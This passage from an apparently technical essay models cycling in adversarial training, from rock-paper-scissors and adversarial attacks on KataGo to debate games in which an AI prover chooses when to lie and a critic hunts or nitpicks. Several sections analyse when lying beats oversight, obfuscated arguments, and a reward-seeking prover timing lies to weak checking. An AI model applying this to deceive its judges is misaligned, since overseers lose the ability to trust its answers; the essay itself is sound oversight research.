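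This differs somewhat from the Dirac-GAN's cycle because the discriminator's margin stayed high and almost constant while the images got worse. Someone watching only the contest between the networks would have seen nothing wrong. Li and colleagues noticed the decline because they could compare the generator's output with real images. They checked FID every 500 steps and reported the best checkpoint, which isn't possible in an oversight game when nobody knows the answers.

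## Strategies that beat one another in a circle

A gradient learner cycles because it takes small steps against an opponent that is also changing. Cycles can also come from the strategies themselves, when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such strategies are non-transitive, and a learner can cycle through them even if it fully beats its latest opponent at every step.

Suppose a developer trains each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player to beat the previous version as often as possible. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, so training appears to make steady progress, even though version 4 is the same player as version 1 and version 3 loses to version 1 every time.

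In fictitious play, a less short-sighted way to learn, each player chooses the best response to the mixture of all its opponent's past moves. Rock-paper-scissors players who learn this way still cycle through the three moves, but the average share of the time they play each one approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

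In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the averages never settle. In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns a point if the numbers match. The second earns a point if its number is one higher than the first's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. The game isn't zero-sum, because neither player loses anything when the other earns a point, and with some pairs of numbers neither player earns one. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

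Suppose both players have mostly chosen 1. The second player moves to 2, and once the second player has chosen 2 most often, the first player follows. The second then moves to 3, the first follows, and so on. Each time a player switches, it stays on the new number about 2.15 times as long as it stayed on the last one, so the latest stay always makes up a large part of the history. The share of past rounds that a player has spent on any one number therefore keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. This failure to converge can't be detected from low rewards, because the players together earn one point per round while they cycle, compared with two thirds of a point at equilibrium.

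Robinson's theorem therefore gives no assurance about games that aren't zero-sum, such as the proposer-critic game of Elasky and colleagues.

### Splitting a table of win rates

Most games mix skill with some rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed how to separate the two in a table of win rates. If player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, let

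$$a_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

be the log-odds of a win, which are positive for the favorite and equally negative for the underdog. A player's rating $r_i$ is the average of its log-odds against all $n$ players, counting 0 against itself. Each entry then splits into two parts:

$$a_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij} .$$

The difference in ratings is the transitive part, and the remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. The Elo ratings used in chess are essentially this kind of average.

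Suppose checkpoint A beats checkpoint B at odds of 16 to 1, B beats checkpoint C at the same odds, and C beats A at 2 to 1. With base-2 logarithms, A's rating is $(0+4-1)/3 = 1$, B's is 0 and C's is −1.

| Match | First player's win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 94% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 94% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A against C | 33% | −1 | 2 | −3 |

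From the ratings alone, one would expect A to beat C 80% of the time, but A usually loses. The ratings also don't contain enough information to recover the cyclic part. Reversing the sign of every entry in the last column would leave the ratings unchanged, but B would then beat A in 80% of their games.

Ratings can leave out much more cyclic structure in larger groups. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives the dimension of the cyclic part as $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ for $n$ checkpoints. For 20 checkpoints, the ratings capture 19 independent numbers and leave out 171.

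*The Network HHD* (2020) points out that a cyclic part produces a ring only if it is large enough relative to the transitive part. If the ratings in the example were 2, 0 and −2, with the same cyclic part, A would beat C at 2 to 1 and there would be no ring. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) objects to tying the transitive part to Elo at all, since players can have a clear order without their log-odds adding up. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all at 2 to 1, the split produces a small cyclic part although there is no ring.

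Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of a circle among real Go programs, made up of two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. The AlphaGo version with a value network won 70% of its games against the version with a policy network. The policy-network version beat Zen every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

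*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared 50 trained agents at Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Every pair played 500 games. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a circle, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If coin flips had decided every match, the figure would be 25%. Luck in close matches probably accounts for some of these circles, but in 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20, the lower-rated agent won by a margin that chance doesn't easily explain.

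*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) extends the split between transitive and cyclic parts from tables to games between neural networks, which have too many possible policies to list. Self-play suits the transitive part, where beating the latest opponent means getting better. In the cyclic part, a player that improves against one opponent gets worse against another.

### Do strong players form fewer rings?

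Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that training soon leaves these rings behind in games people enjoy playing, which would make the rings matter less. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of non-transitivity as the width. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

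"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies of middling skill that beat one another in a circle. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair. Strategies built this way can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a ring in which each strategy beats the next. Go leaves room for about 1,000 bits of signalling, which gives a ring of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that training would run into such a ring.

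The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues, who created about 1,000 tree-search players for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players searched to different depths, and some tried to lose. The researchers computed the equilibrium of the whole group, set aside the players it included as the first "Nash cluster", and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling skill.

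They found a similar shape among 900 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, but warn that the shape partly reflects how AlphaStar was trained. Its later agents trained to beat the early ones, which never trained against them, so the early agents look as if they were trying to lose. *JiangJun* (2023) provides better evidence from a full-sized game. In more than 10,000 records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) games from an online platform, non-transitivity was also greatest at middling strength.

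The pattern was different in Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of units among several fields and win each field where they have more units than their opponent. The clusters kept growing with skill, because any fixed division loses to some other division. Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards, seemed to resemble Blotto.

Unlike debate, none of these games has a judge who can be fooled, but there are still reasons to hope that debate narrows at the top. If the players take turns and the judge is fixed, there is in principle a best way to argue, as in chess. Czarnecki and colleagues expect a learner with a good starting point, such as one trained to imitate people, to begin above the widest part. A language model may have such a starting point, because it has learned from a vast amount of human argument before its first debate.

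But debate shares some of the features that make Blotto wide. With a limit on words, a prover must choose which claims to support and a critic must choose which to attack, and any predictable choice leaves something undefended. If the judge is fallible, two debaters may also win by exploiting different mistakes, and each may be good at exposing only some of the other tricks. More skill could then mean more ways to win. The spinning top is therefore weak evidence that strong debaters won't cycle, and Go gives a further reason for doubt.

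### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it couldn't pass while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large loop of stones and captured the whole loop. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because the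 stones form a loop, not because the strategies beat one another in a circle.

The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

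The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the spinning-top prediction that play becomes mostly transitive at high skill. A defender of that prediction could reply that KataGo, though superhuman, is still far from perfect play. Even then, training a model to play better than every human doesn't guarantee that it has reached the level where play is mostly transitive.

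The example also shows how much the measured shape depends on which players are included. If the stronger player in each pairing always wins, Nash clustering of KataGo, a professional, an amateur and the adversary gives an equilibrium with a third of the weight each on KataGo, the professional and the adversary, and none on the amateur. The adversary is therefore in the top cluster, although the amateur beats it. Czarnecki and colleagues used general-purpose search players, none of them trained against a particular opponent, so their sample was unlikely to include a player like the adversary.

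To find the attack in this ring, Wang and colleagues had to train a separate network from random weights against a fixed opponent. KataGo had not found the attack in years of self-play. Strategies can therefore beat one another in a circle without ordinary self-play training cycling through them.

### Training the weakness away

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

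In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new cyclic adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary beat the same network in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated method, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. A third adversary, also cyclic, then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

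Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense gave some protection when KataGo searched more deeply.

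Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes it, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions.

Over the nine rounds, with at least 16 visits, each new defender could typically beat all the earlier adversaries, and the newer adversaries could also beat the older defenders. If training had been cycling, old attacks would have started to work again. Both sides made lasting progress, but the defender always had some weakness left, so a failed defense is not enough to show that training is cycling.

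Top players still talk about the weakness. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a livestream in which the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine extra stones. This was only a remark, but Wang and colleagues had already reported that one of their team won after giving a program nine stones. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, Korea's top player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo with ordinary play in July 2026, after losing the previous game (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 羊城晚报, 2026).

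### Forgetting

According to Tseng and colleagues, old attacks kept failing because the defender's training data still included games from every earlier round. Without those games, the defender might have lost the defenses it no longer needed. A neural network stores its skills in shared weights, so learning something new can damage an old skill that has stopped affecting the reward. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers and lost that ability as it learned to add two.

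Forgetting can make training cycle even when the game itself does not force it to. For example, a game might have three tricks, each with its own defense, and a network might be able to learn all three defenses at once. If the network trains only against the latest trick, it may lose the first defense while learning the third. The first trick then works again, even though a player who had kept all three defenses would beat every opponent in the sequence.

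The nine rounds don't prove that old data prevented this, because Tseng and colleagues didn't repeat them without the old games. The adversaries also complicate the explanation, because they could still beat earlier defenders even though games from one round had left their training data by the end of the next. Perhaps an attack that works on a well-defended opponent usually works on a weaker one too, so the adversaries had less to retain.

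The cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in debate also depends on forgetting, and it would stop if a debater kept the skill of exposing lies. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, even a player who remembered every opponent would have no single move that beats them all.

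## When honesty itself would rise and fall

A prover could cycle through ten ways of writing the same correct proof, and it wouldn't matter to its users. Honesty itself rises and falls only if honesty wins against some critics, lying wins against others, and each behavior encourages the kind of critic that defeats it. A game with four outcomes is enough to work out when that happens.

### A prover that may lie and a critic that may nitpick

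Suppose the prover either answers honestly or lies. The critic either hunts for lies, by checking the answer and reporting any real flaw, or nitpicks, by raising whatever doubt the judge is likely to believe. The table gives the share of games the prover wins; the critic wins the rest. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Critic hunts | Critic nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Prover is honest | $a = 0.9$ | $b = 0.5$ |
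| Prover lies | $c = 0.2$ | $d = 0.8$ |

A hunter rarely finds anything wrong with honest answers, but a nitpicker persuades this judge to reject half of them. Nitpicking usually fails against a lie written to please the judge, but an accurate objection usually succeeds.

Let $p$ be the probability that the prover is honest and $q$ the probability that the critic hunts. An honest prover wins with probability $0.5 + 0.4q$ and a lying one with probability $0.8 - 0.6q$, so the prover is indifferent at $q = 0.3$. The prover wins with probability $0.2 + 0.7p$ against a hunter and $0.8 - 0.3p$ against a nitpicker, so the critic is indifferent at $p = 0.6$. At the only equilibrium, the prover is honest 60% of the time, the critic hunts 30% of the time, and the prover wins 62% of games.

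This game fails as an oversight game even if training converges, because the prover lies on 40% of questions at equilibrium. Methods that stop the cycling would hold the honesty rate at 60%. The developer would have to change the payoffs to raise that rate.

Under replicator dynamics, the two probabilities change at the rates

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(q - 0.3), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(0.6 - p).$$

The quantity $p^{0.6}(1-p)^{0.4}q^{0.3}(1-q)^{0.7}$ stays constant, so the players move around a closed loop. Suppose the prover starts out honest 90% of the time and the critic starts out hunting 30% of the time. Hunting rarely succeeds against such an honest prover, so the critic turns to nitpicking, and hunting falls to about 5%. Lying is now the better strategy, and honesty drops to about 23%. With so many lies to catch, hunting climbs to about 68%, which makes honesty the better strategy again and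 brings the prover back to 90%. Over a full loop, the honesty rate averages exactly 60%.

The prover's win rate barely reflects any of this. It equals

$$0.62 + (p - 0.6)(q - 0.3),$$

which on this loop stays between about 54% and 69%. It is exactly 62% both when the prover is most honest and when it is least honest.

### Four conditions for a cycle

The cycle depends on four inequalities. Honesty must beat lying against a hunter ($a > c$), and lying must beat honesty against a nitpicker ($d > b$). The critic must do better by nitpicking against an honest prover ($a > b$) and by hunting against a liar ($d > c$). When all four hold, honesty leads to nitpicking, nitpicking to lying, lying to hunting, and hunting back to honesty.

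If exactly one inequality is reversed, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and replicator dynamics converge to it. Whether the prover ends up honest depends on which inequality it is:

| What changes | Where training settles |
|---|---|
| Nitpicked truths win more often than nitpicked lies ($b > d$) | Honest prover, nitpicking critic |
| Hunting works better than nitpicking even against an honest prover ($b > a$) | Honest prover, hunting critic |
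| Hunting works worse than nitpicking against a liar ($c > d$) | Lying prover, nitpicking critic |
| Lies beat a hunter more often than the truth does ($c > a$) | Lying prover, hunting critic |

So a training run that has stopped cycling may have converged on lying. The outcome in a real protocol depends on which of these inequalities hold, and that depends mostly on the judge.

### How the judge's errors move the equilibrium

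When all four inequalities hold, the equilibrium honesty rate is

$$p^* = \frac{d-c}{(d-c)+(a-b)} .$$

Here $d-c$ is what the critic gains by hunting when the prover lies, and $a-b$ is what it gains by nitpicking when the prover is honest. The prover's honesty rate has to leave the critic indifferent between hunting and nitpicking, so the critic's incentives determine that rate.

If the developer makes honest answers safer against hunting, so that $a$ rises from 0.9 to 1, the equilibrium honesty rate falls from 60% to about 55%, even though the change seems to reward honesty. The rate falls because hunting honest provers has become even less worthwhile.

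A better way to raise honesty is to make the judge harder to fool with nitpicking, which raises $b$. The next table varies $b$ and holds the other three win rates fixed. Its last column gives the period of a small cycle around the equilibrium, in the time units of the replicator equations.

| Honest win rate against nitpicking | Honesty at equilibrium | Hunting at equilibrium | Length of a small cycle |
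|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 30% | 28 |
| 0.60 | 67% | 22% | 36 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 12.5% | 55 |
| 0.79 | 85% | 1% | 208 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 0% | no cycle |

At 0.85, honesty wins more often than lying whatever the critic does. The odds of a lie then halve at least once every 14 time units, and lying never comes back. The equilibrium changes abruptly at 0.8, from about 14% lies just below that value to none just above it.

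The cycle also slows as the judge approaches that threshold. At 0.79, one cycle takes more than seven times as long as at 0.50, so a training run of fixed length might show only a slow rise in honesty and end before the fall. A developer who had improved the judge could easily mistake this for convergence.

The judge can also fail to recognize a lie that the critic has correctly exposed, which raises $c$. If lies survived hunting half the time instead of a fifth, equilibrium honesty would drop from 60% to 43%. In the extreme, the judge would favor a false answer however well the critic refuted it. Irving and colleagues worried about this because people have belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking majority votes among several judges, improving the instructions, and giving more weight to people who judge well.

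"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with handwritten digits that gives some idea of how often a lie can beat a weak judge. Two players saw an image and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier, which then picked the winner. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels and no advance commitment, the honest player won only 51% of the games in which it moved first.

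These players used tree search and didn't learn from game to game, so they couldn't have cycled. In the six-pixel game with advance commitment, the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, because the judge was easily persuaded that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. A prover trained in a game like this might stay honest about most digits and lie consistently about a few. Its overall honesty rate would then stay steady below 100%, without cycling.

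### When the critic forgets how to hunt

The cycle that Irving and colleagues imagined can occur even if nitpicking doesn't sway the judge. To model it, suppose an honest prover wins 70% of the time against either critic, while a liar wins 20% of the time against a hunter and 90% against a nitpicker. A liar who goes unchallenged can win more often than an honest prover because the liar can choose whatever answer the judge finds most plausible.

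Honesty now pays only if

$$0.7 > 0.9 - 0.7q ,$$

so the critic must hunt more than 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. Against an honest prover, the critic earns the same whether it hunts or nitpicks. Any combination of a fully honest prover and a critic that hunts more than 29% of the time is therefore an equilibrium, and without forgetting, training would settle at one of them.

Now suppose that hunting skill decays by 5% of its current level per unit of time unless the critic gets to use it:

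$$\dot p = p(1-p)(0.7q - 0.2), \qquad \dot q = 0.7\,q(1-q)(1-p) - 0.05\,q .$$

The honest equilibria disappear. Against an honest prover, the critic's hunting decays, and once it drops below 29%, the prover does better by lying. The two can balance only when hunting is at 29% and lying is at 10%, which is just enough lying to keep the critic's hunting from decaying.

Unlike the nitpicking game, this one converges. Near the balance point, the players spiral inward, and each lap takes about 67 time units and roughly halves their distance from it, though the early swings can be large. If training has produced a prover that is 99% honest and a critic that hunts 90% of the time, lies first become even rarer, falling below 0.02% of answers after about 23 time units. They return to 1% around time 60, when hunting has fallen to about 5%, and by time 90 the prover is lying on almost half of all questions.

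Slower forgetting reduces lying at the balance point, but the spiral takes longer to get there. The share of lies at that point is twice the decay rate, so a rate of 0.01 would bring it down to 2%. Each turn of the spiral would then last about 140 time units and remove only a quarter of the remaining distance.

Irving and colleagues came close to this point when they discussed sudden defections, such as an agent learning to manipulate the judge. They wrote that a system is safer if its agents stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct a large defection. They warned that a system protected only by its agents' honesty probably isn't stable when disturbed. In the model, this is the situation when the prover still answers honestly after hunting has fallen below 29%.

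Lies that become rare enough might also disappear for good. The equations allow a behavior to recover from any positive probability, but a real training run can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a run samples 128 answers per update and one answer in 5,000 is a lie, about 39 updates pass between lies. Those updates might remove lying completely, or they might equally bring it back when the critic has had little recent training on lies.

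### Whether honesty is a strict equilibrium

An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by switching to any other strategy. Small deviations from a strict equilibrium die out under replicator dynamics, so a strict honest equilibrium would be the best protection against cycling once training got close to it.

The case for an equilibrium in which the prover is honest begins with the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true and the judge can recognise a good refutation, a prover that lies to a competent critic loses. Suppose also that an honest prover wins 80% of the time against a critic that hunts down its real mistakes and 90% against one that nitpicks. Hunting is then the critic's better strategy whether or not the prover is honest, and honesty is the prover's best reply, so neither player gains by switching.

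This protection weakens as the prover gets better. As the prover makes fewer mistakes, its honest answers win more often against a hunter, and eventually nitpicking becomes the better strategy for the critic. Even then, lying returns only if it wins more often than honesty against a nitpicker. But the prover's improvement also leaves the critic without practice at hunting, which starts the forgetting cycle.

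A perfect judge wouldn't make the equilibrium strict either, because a critic facing an honest and accurate prover would lose whatever it did. Irving and colleagues note that behavior near the equilibrium depends on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out. Based on the model, it may help to reward finding real flaws, even minor ones, as long as the judge can tell them from invented ones.

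The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* reaches a similar difficulty in a different way. It proposes a debate in which a player earns 1 point for an objection that seems decisive to the judge, and the player whose statement was defeated loses 2. Players can also concede without losing any more points. If every bad argument has an honest refutation, honesty is an equilibrium, because the other player would immediately refute a false objection.

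But true arguments may also have convincing false refutations, which the essay calls pseudo-defeaters. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because an honest opponent concedes to an honest objection instead of answering it with a pseudo-defeater. Honesty can lose its advantage against a mixed group of opponents, because true and false statements may be equally open to attack. The game can then have many equilibria, and the essay leaves open how training would find the honest one.

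The scoring gives a rough test of whether honesty is rewarded. An objection to a lie earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 2 if the opponent defeats it, so a successful objection has to be more than twice as likely as a successful false reply. The essay concludes that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. A general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Few real subjects are likely to meet that standard throughout, and a prover that chooses its own lies will search for cases that fall short of it.

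The essay also points out that honest players concede as soon as they can, which leaves little training data from the later stages of a debate, where a player learns to defeat dishonest objections. This is the same forgetting problem in a game with quite different payoffs. A later edit to the essay withdrew much of the argument for this scoring system, because if a dishonest player could always find another convincing reply, no human judge could tell the honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

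### Flaws that are expensive to find

The model leaves out the effort of finding a flaw. Suppose hunting lowers the critic's payoff by 0.1 of a win, perhaps because careful checking takes up space that it could have used for persuasion. In the nitpicking game, the critic then becomes indifferent at 50% honesty instead of 60%. The prover can therefore lie more often before hunting becomes worthwhile, even though only the critic's payoff has changed.

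The flaw could also be too hard for the critic to find at all. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater offers a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false without being able to name a false step. Pointing out that the argument is long and suspicious doesn't help much, since a correct argument can be long too.

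In the nitpicking game, obfuscation raises the liar's win rate against a hunter. If that rate rose from 0.2 to 0.7, equilibrium honesty would fall to 20%. Above 0.8, the critic would do better to nitpick even against a liar, so it would always nitpick, the prover would always lie, and training would converge. Obfuscation can therefore end a cycle by making lying stable, which is worse than cycling.

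UK AISI describes the same problem in computational terms. It says that in earlier forms of recursive debate, where players break a question into smaller ones, a dishonest debater using little computation can force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, is designed to remove this advantage.

### Who has to lie

Some protocols assign dishonest roles, like the "sneaky" prover of Kirchner and colleagues. Irving and colleagues preferred to let both debaters choose their answers, partly to avoid explicitly training models to deceive. Their digit experiment did assign one debater to lie, to test whether the honest debater would win.

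Assigned liars also give the critic practice even when every other prover is honest. In the forgetting model, the critic needs to face lies 10% of the time for hunting to stay at 29%, and if the developer supplies more than that, voluntary lying dies out. The threshold in the nitpicking game is 40%, above which the critic would hunt constantly and the other provers would become fully honest. If the critic faced assigned liars 20% of the time, the other provers' honesty rate would rise from 60% to 75%.

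These calculations assume that the critic can't recognise an assigned liar and that assigned lies resemble the ones a free prover would choose. If assigned lies are different, the critic may become good at catching them but remain weak against freely chosen ones. The developer would also be training a model to lie well, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A critic that sees only lies could develop the opposite fault and make false accusations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. Some rewards taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations worked better, but Rosu and Wang still had to include innocent models to keep false accusations rare. In their best version, innocent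 models made up half of each training batch. That auditor scored 99.6 on their measure of avoiding false positives and exceeded Opus 4.6, a much larger model, in audit quality.

The auditors learned to nitpick, and training on innocent targets prevented it. Rosu and Wang could use innocent targets because they had planted the misbehavior, so they knew which models were innocent. In an oversight game on questions nobody can answer, the developer doesn't know which of the freely chosen answers are honest, and a judge who is persuaded by nitpicking will keep rewarding it.

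Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the prover, which removes some of the pressure to invent flaws but also allows the critic to stop looking for real ones. A critic that has learned to agree with everything will leave the first lies it meets unchallenged, as will one that has lost the ability to find flaws.

### One network, many questions

The prover and the critic are often the same network. Irving and colleagues recommend sharing weights because it keeps the players equally strong, so neither can tell lies that are too sophisticated for the other. They also suggest giving each player access to the other's earlier internal activations, which should make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". This would help the critic know when to look for lies, but it would still have to convince the judge.

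Shared weights also mean that an update to one role changes the other. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this kind of spillover in reinforcement learning. As in replicator dynamics, the probability of a response changes in proportion to that probability's current value. But the size and direction of the change also depend on the rewards of other responses, including those to other prompts, weighted by how strongly the two responses are linked.

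Adding such a link to the nitpicking game has little effect. If nitpicking and lying draw on the same willingness to mislead, so that every push toward one also gives half as strong a push toward the other, players near the equilibrium spiral toward it, but each lap closes only about 22% of the distance. If hunting for lies instead taught the model how to tell them, a link of the same strength would push them about 27% farther away per lap. Both results depend on the win rates and would reverse if the equilibrium hunting rate were closer to 50% than the equilibrium honesty rate, so sharing weights does not always stop the cycling.

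Whether the prover can learn a separate policy for each kind of question may matter more. Suppose a nitpicked truth wins 85% of the time on half the questions, where the judge resists nitpicking, and 50% on the rest, where the judge falls for it. A prover with a separate policy for each half would become fully honest on the first and average 60% honesty on the second. If it could learn only one general tendency to be honest or not, its honesty would depend on the average win rate of 67.5%, and equilibrium honesty would be about 73% on all questions. The prover would then sometimes lie even on questions where lying never improved its chance of winning. If the judge resisted nitpicking on more than 86% of questions, the prover would instead be honest even where the judge is easy to fool.

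Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning spreads traits that it doesn't explicitly reward. They use an equation that the biologist George Price developed for natural selection. For a trait that can be read off an answer, the change in its average level is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) ,$$

where $s$ is the answer's score on the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. If $s$ is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a lie, the right-hand side becomes $p(1-p)(\omega_H - \omega_L)$, with $\omega_H$ and $\omega_L$ the average factors for honest answers and lies. This is replicator dynamics in a single step.

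Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on correctness. The equation closely tracked changes during training in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. In a simpler simulation, a trait that the reward ignored rose when it was positively correlated with good answers and fell when the correlation was negative.

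These experiments used a fixed reward. In an oversight game the critic is also learning, so the covariance between honesty and reinforcement can change sign during the run. A single measurement would then show only whether honesty was rising or falling at that moment.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. In an honesty cycle, it could help show whether honesty is spreading because it wins debates or as a side effect of updates on other questions. The framework wasn't designed for critics that adapt, so a developer following a cycle would have to measure the pressures again as the critic changed.

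Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer, would make such a cycle much sharper. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes this trait more likely to emerge. In an oversight game, the reward comes from the judge. A reward-seeking prover in the nitpicking game that noticed how often critics were hunting could be honest whenever the rate was above 30% and lie whenever it was below. It wouldn't have to learn honesty or lying separately for each kind of question, so its answers could all switch together.

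Without such links, a prover's honesty can cycle independently on different kinds of question. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved recurrence for whole networks of zero-sum games as well as for single pairs of players, so having many games at once doesn't remove the cycling. But the cycles may peak at different times. A prover might be 90% honest about mathematics while it is 23% honest about medicine, and later the reverse, so that its overall honesty rate stays close to 60% throughout training.

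## Update order, update speed and judges that learn

Cycling requires both players to keep adapting to each other. If the critic adapted fully before every change to the prover, the prover would always be playing against the best reply to its own current policy. The prover would then be the leader and the critic the follower, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Developers can approximate this order by giving the critic many more updates than the prover.

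### A prover that leads

In the nitpicking game, a prover that is honest with probability $p$ wins $0.2 + 0.7p$ of its games against a hunter and $0.8 - 0.3p$ against a nitpicker. A fully adapted critic picks whichever is lower, so a leading prover climbs

$$\min(0.2 + 0.7p,\; 0.8 - 0.3p).$$

When the prover is honest less than 60% of the time, the critic hunts, and the prover gains by becoming more honest. Above 60%, the critic nitpicks, and the prover gains by lying more. The prover therefore moves to 60% and stays there, apart from steps back and forth that are smaller at lower learning rates. Leadership removes the cycle in honesty but doesn't reduce the lying, since 60% is also the honesty rate at the ordinary equilibrium.

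The critic, meanwhile, never settles, and switches completely between hunting and nitpicking whenever the prover's honesty crosses 60%. If the critic led instead, it would settle at 30% hunting, and the prover would switch between complete honesty and complete dishonesty. The prover's honesty would average 60%, but any single checkpoint would be at one extreme or the other. A developer who wants steady honesty should therefore have the prover lead.

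The order matters even more if neither player can mix its behaviors. A leading prover would then choose honesty, which wins 50% of games against the critic's best reply, while lying wins only 20%. If the critic led, it would commit to nitpicking, and the prover would lie and win 80%. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) gives the general rule that in a zero-sum game following is never worse than leading, and is strictly better if the game has no equilibrium. A language model can mix because it samples its answers. When both players can mix, the prover wins 62% in either order.

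Leadership helps more in the forgetting game, where nitpicking doesn't sway the judge. Against a fully adapted critic, a lying prover wins 20% of the time and an honest one wins 70%, so a leading prover becomes completely honest. The critic may still forget how to hunt for lies while there are none to catch. But if it relearns as soon as lies reappear, before the prover's next update, the prover never gains by lying.

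### Why a faster critic is not enough

Suppose the critic in the nitpicking game simply learns $K$ times as fast as the prover:

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(q - 0.3), \qquad \dot q = K\,q(1-q)(0.6 - p).$$

The players still move around a closed loop, because

$$K\big[0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)\big] + 0.3\log q + 0.7\log(1-q)$$

stays constant. From the earlier starting point of 90% honesty and 30% hunting, honesty still falls to about 23%, whatever the value of $K$. The critic's swings get wider. With equal speeds hunting falls to about 5%, but with $K = 10$ it falls to about four in a million. A real critic that learned from sampled outputs would probably have stopped hunting for good by then.

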